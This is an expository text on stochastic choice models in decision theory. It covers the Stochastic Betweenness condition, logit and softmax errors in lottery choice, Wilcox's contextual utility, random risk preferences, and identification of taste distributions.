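For two lotteries a and b, let m be the lottery in which a coin toss decides whether the person plays a or b. The Stochastic Betweenness condition of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues says that there is a deadline at which, for every a and b, the person chooses a over m exactly as often as m over b, so that m is a stochastic midpoint of a and b.

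They prove that a multinomial logit process satisfies this condition exactly when u is linear in probabilities. By Luce's formula, equal choice frequencies mean equal payoff gaps, so u(m) lies halfway between u(a) and u(b). Repeating this step, as with the juice mixtures, extends the result to every other probability. The payoff of any lottery is then the average payoff of its prizes, as in expected utility, and the two utilities are the same function up to the choice of zero and unit. The condition only needs to hold at one deadline because payoff gaps keep the same proportions at every deadline. If there is an initial bias, the argument still works with weights of evidence in place of choice frequencies.

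A person can rank lotteries by expected utility and still violate Stochastic Betweenness. Suppose a, m and b have expected utilities of 4, 2.5 and 1, and the person chooses each lottery with probability proportional to its expected utility. They choose a over m 62% of the time and m over b 71% of the time. These choices fit the multinomial logit, with the logarithm of expected utility as the psychometric utility. Charles Holt and Susan Laury used a formula of this type in 2002 to estimate risk aversion. With unlimited time, this person would make the same choices as someone who satisfies Stochastic Betweenness, so the two differ only in their errors.

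The condition doesn't restrict how u curves over money, because the midpoint of two lotteries that pay 20 and 80 euros for sure is a coin toss between those amounts, not a sure 50 euros. If the options were amounts of money instead of lotteries, the midpoint would be 50 euros, and the condition would make u linear in money. An analyst who used that midpoint for lotteries would be assuming that people are indifferent to risk.

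The Allais paradox, a well-known problem for expected utility, tests the condition. The first choice is between a million euros for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. If u is linear in probabilities, the payoff gap between the safer and the riskier option is 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0) in both choices, with prizes in millions, so an unbiased softmax chooser should take the safer option equally often in both. But many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second.

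### Do choices follow differences in expected utility?

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran the first well-known test in 1951, with bets on poker dice. They offered the same bet many times, varying the prize, and the share of bets that a person accepted rose smoothly as the prize grew. They treated the prize at which a person accepted half the time as the point of indifference, and built that person's utility from such points.

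Their curves look like the softmax curve, but they are weak evidence that utility gaps determine choice frequencies, because the method guarantees a frequency of 50% at a gap of zero. The published curves were also selected examples of individual participants.

Fitting a model to all of a person's choices can produce the same pattern even when the choices are random. In a card-betting study published in 2022, researchers simulated 93 people who accepted or rejected 170 bets at random. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and plotted the choices against the fitted utility gaps, which gave a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve disappeared when they estimated utility from half of the choices and plotted the other half.

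They then ran the experiment with 96 students, three of whom they excluded because they didn't understand the task. Each trial used a red deck and a black deck, each with ten cards numbered 1 to 10. The student saw one red card and two black ones, and could pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would beat the red one. If the red card is an 8 and the black cards are a 2 and a 4, two of the remaining eight black cards win, so the chance is 25%. A prize of 40 cents would make this bet fair, but the student might be offered 24 cents. Prizes ranged from half to one and a half times the fair amount.

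The researchers estimated each student's utility from the odd-numbered trials and used it to predict the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. Students chose against their estimated utility 27% of the time. They did so in about half of the choices when the gap in expected utility was close to zero, and in almost none when it was largest. Decisions took about two seconds on average, and took longest when the gap was small. Gaps in expected value, which ignore attitudes to risk, predicted choices less well and had no clear relation to response times. The numerical distance between the cards, which doesn't affect the payoff once the winning cards are known, had little effect on choices.

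This is much better evidence than a fitted curve, and it supports the assumption that choices become more reliable as the utility gap grows. It doesn't establish the logistic shape or the linearity that Stochastic Betweenness requires, because the researchers assumed expected utility when they estimated the gaps.

The errors might also arise before the person compares any utilities. Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, presents a model by Khaw and colleagues in which people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive weights. Their sense of an amount is its logarithm plus noise. They allow for the noise by adjusting their impressions towards the amounts they usually see, and then choose the option with the higher expected amount of money.

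Woodford gives noise and prior values that reproduce one of Mosteller and Nogee's curves. With those values, a person choosing between a certain amount and an even chance of a prize twice as large takes the gamble 31% of the time, although both options have the same average payoff. The prize has to be 2.10 times the certain amount before they take the gamble half the time. This person cares only about the average amount of money, but an analyst would call them risk-averse and estimate a curved u.

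The model also predicts that choice frequencies depend on the ratio of the prize to the certain amount, not on the size of the stakes. Experiments by Khaw and colleagues support this prediction, which most models based on utility differences do not make.

Deadlines would also cause a problem for the psychometric reading. Suppose that a shorter deadline doubles the noise in perceiving amounts. The point of indifference then moves from 2.10 to 2.45 times the certain amount, because the person relies more on the adjustment. If the prize is 2.25 times the certain amount, they take the gamble 75% of the time under the long deadline and 34% under the short one. No single u fits both rates, so this person violates Consistency. The card experiment doesn't rule out such a model, since it tested noise only in numbers that didn't affect the payoff.

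### When risk-averse people seem to take more risks

Suppose people compare expected utilities, and the softmax formula turns the difference into a choice probability. Economists often use the utility function u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or ln x when ρ = 1. ρ is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for someone more risk-averse. The table shows choices between 50 euros for certain and an even chance of 20 or 80 euros, with the noise parameter set to 0.5.

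| Risk aversion ρ | Certainty equivalent of gamble | Utility gap | Takes the 50 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €50.00 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | €47.54 | 0.93 | 86.6% |
| 0.5 | €45.00 | 0.73 | 81.0% |
| 1 | €40.00 | 0.22 | 61.0% |
| 2 | €32.00 | 0.01 | 50.6% |

Someone with ρ = 2 values the gamble at only 32 euros but takes it almost as often as the certain 50. The probability of choosing the safe option peaks at about ρ = 0.26 and then falls, because an extra euro adds less utility as ρ rises. One more euro on top of x euros adds about x^(−ρ) to utility, which at 50 euros is 0.14 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.0004 when ρ = 2. The utility gap between the options shrinks as this marginal utility falls, while the noise stays at 0.5.

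Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, traces the difficulty to the definition of greater risk aversion. One person is more risk-averse than another if, for any three amounts of money, the utility gain from the lowest to the middle amount is a larger share of the gain from the lowest to the highest. In the example, the gain from 20 to 50 euros is 50% of the full gain at ρ = 0, 58% at ρ = 0.5 and 80% at ρ = 2. Risk aversion therefore determines the ratios of utility differences, but softmax choice probabilities depend on their absolute size.

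The unit of utility is arbitrary, and changing it can solve the problem for one pair of lotteries but not for another. If we measure money in units of 50 euros, the utility gaps for ρ = 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.10, 0.22 and 0.56, so more risk-averse people choose the safe option more often. But if we keep this unit and multiply all the prizes by ten, the gaps become 0.32, 0.22 and 0.06, and the order reverses again. Wilcox considers five common ways of scaling utility and argues that none works for every pair of lotteries.

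Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that the problem is general and warn that it can bias estimates of risk aversion. It can also make two people indistinguishable. With noise of 0.5, someone with ρ = 0.12 and someone with ρ = 0.5 both take the 50 euros 81% of the time. More pairs of lotteries can separate them, but their noise may also differ, and the trade-off between payoff and noise then makes the estimates less precise. Olschewski and colleagues illustrate this with the same gamble. When offered 2 euros less than the gamble is worth to them, a mildly risk-averse person takes the gamble 68% of the time and a risk-seeking person 99%, although both have the same consistency parameter.

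Apesteguia and Ballester find the same problem with choices over time. Suppose a person multiplies the value of money by δ for each year of waiting, and chooses between 100 euros in one year and 120 in two, with noise of 10 euros. They take the earlier payment 88% of the time if δ is 0.5, but only 62% if δ is 0.05, because a person that impatient values both payments very little.

None of this contradicts a softmax process for a single person, whose u and λ are fixed. Problems arise when an analyst assumes the same noise for people with different u, or treats ρ alone as a measure of how cautiously someone will choose.

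### Scaling the noise and randomising the taste

Wilcox proposes a model called contextual utility, which divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. The log-odds of taking the safer lottery S over the riskier lottery T are

(U(S) − U(T)) / (λ × (u(best) − u(worst))),

where U is expected utility. The model compares the gap with a range that shrinks along with it as ρ rises. With noise of 0.1, the person in the table takes the 50 euros 60% of the time at ρ = 0.25, then 69%, 83% and 95% at ρ = 0.5, 1 and 2.

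Apesteguia and Ballester favour letting ρ vary from one occasion to the next instead of adding noise to the comparison. The person always takes the lottery with the higher expected utility for that occasion's ρ. The probability of the safe choice is the probability that ρ is above the value at which the two lotteries are equally good. Raising every value of ρ by the same amount never lowers this probability. In the example, the two options are equally good at ρ = 0. If ρ has a logistic distribution with a scale of 0.5, people with an average ρ of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 take the 50 euros 62%, 73%, 88% and 98% of the time.

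Both repairs restore the right order, but they have different side effects. The next table shows how often a person with ρ = 1 takes the first option. In the last column, ρ is 1 on average.

| Choice | Fixed noise | Noise scaled by range | Random ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50, or an even chance of €20 or €80 | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| €50, or an even chance of €49 or €51 | 50% | 51% | 88% |
| €80 or €50, both certain | 72% | over 99.9% | 100% |
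| Even chance of €20 or €80, or of €19 or €80 | 51% | 54% | 100% |

With fixed noise, the model predicts that a person chooses 50 euros over 80 more than a quarter of the time, which is absurd. Scaling the noise solves this, but the person would still often choose a lottery paying 19 or 80 euros over a better one paying 20 or 80. With random ρ, the model predicts no such mistakes, because more money is better at every ρ. This is too strict. When one option in an earlier betting experiment was better whatever the person's attitude to risk, people still made errors, though fewer as the difference in expected value grew.

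When ρ is random, how often a person chooses an option also no longer reflects how strongly they prefer it, as is generally the case when tastes vary. The person takes the 50 euros 88% of the time whether the alternative lottery pays 30 euros more or less than that or only 1 euro more or less, because the point of indifference is ρ = 0 in both cases.

Contextual utility keeps the link, but only relative to the prizes in the pair. It is a moderate utility model in which the distance between two lotteries is the range of their prizes. That range can depend on prizes too unlikely to matter much. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 euros to both options barely changes the utility gap, but it lowers the probability of taking the 50 euros from 83% to 59%. The model also lacks the single noise level that makes payoffs comparable across all pairs.

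Some evidence suggests that the noise in people's choices depends on the range of amounts. Woodford describes experiments by Frydman and Jin in which choices between lotteries were noisier when the amounts varied more widely across the whole session. The relevant range in these experiments came from the other trials, whereas contextual utility uses only the pair being compared.

Wilcox compared the models on choices that John Hey and Chris Orme had published in 1994. Contextual utility fitted the choices better than the fixed-noise and random-preference models, and its advantage was larger in predicting choices than in fitting them. Both results held whether the models weighted utilities by the stated probabilities or by distorted ones. The published version, Wilcox (2011), says more cautiously that contextual utility explains and predicts choices as well as or better than the other models.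 This is only one data set, and the card-betting experiment doesn't decide between the models either, because its conclusions were the same when the researchers replaced noisy utility with random risk preferences.

### Recovering the distribution of tastes

Random risk preferences are useful for measurement only if their distribution can be inferred from choices. In general, different distributions can produce the same choice frequencies. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that this cannot happen when the options are lotteries and every preference satisfies expected utility.

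Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for prizes in money that choice frequencies determine the distribution of utilities. Suppose the prizes are 0, 50 and 100 euros, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1 for every taste, so that only u(50) varies. A person has a lottery that gives each prize some probability, and is offered a change that raises the chance of 50 euros by 10 percentage points while lowering the chance of 100 euros by 6 points and of nothing by 4. They keep the original lottery exactly when 0.10u(50) is below 0.06, or u(50) is below 0.6. If they keep it 30% of the time, u(50) is below 0.6 on 30% of occasions. Changing the 6 points to other amounts traces out the whole distribution of u(50). With more prizes, similar offers reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem these determine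 the joint distribution.

The recovered distribution shows how often the person has each attitude to risk, but not how much they care about the outcome. Setting the utility of the best prize to 1 and the worst to 0 on every occasion removes any difference in intensity between occasions. The proof also assumes that people make no errors. If they sometimes misjudge a lottery, their choice frequencies reflect both their mistakes and their tastes.

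Lin shows that the result still holds for some departures from expected utility, which the Allais paradox illustrates. One is disappointment aversion, Gul's 1991 theory, in which prizes better than the lottery's own value can count for less. For example, an even chance of prizes with utilities 0 and 1 might be worth 1/3 instead of 1/2. Choices still reveal the joint distribution of u and the disappointment parameter.

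Choices between lotteries do not always reveal how common each taste is when tastes need only satisfy betweenness, a weaker condition than expected utility. On a diagram of lotteries over three prizes, equally good lotteries form a straight line under either condition. These lines are all parallel under expected utility, so the slope at one lottery gives the slope everywhere, but under betweenness the slope can change from lottery to lottery. Choices reveal how often each slope occurs at each lottery, but not always which slopes occur together in the same taste.

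Weighted expected utility is a special case of betweenness that gives every prize a weight as well as a utility. Lin proves that choices identify the distribution of weighted expected utility preferences when there are three prizes, but not when there are four or more.
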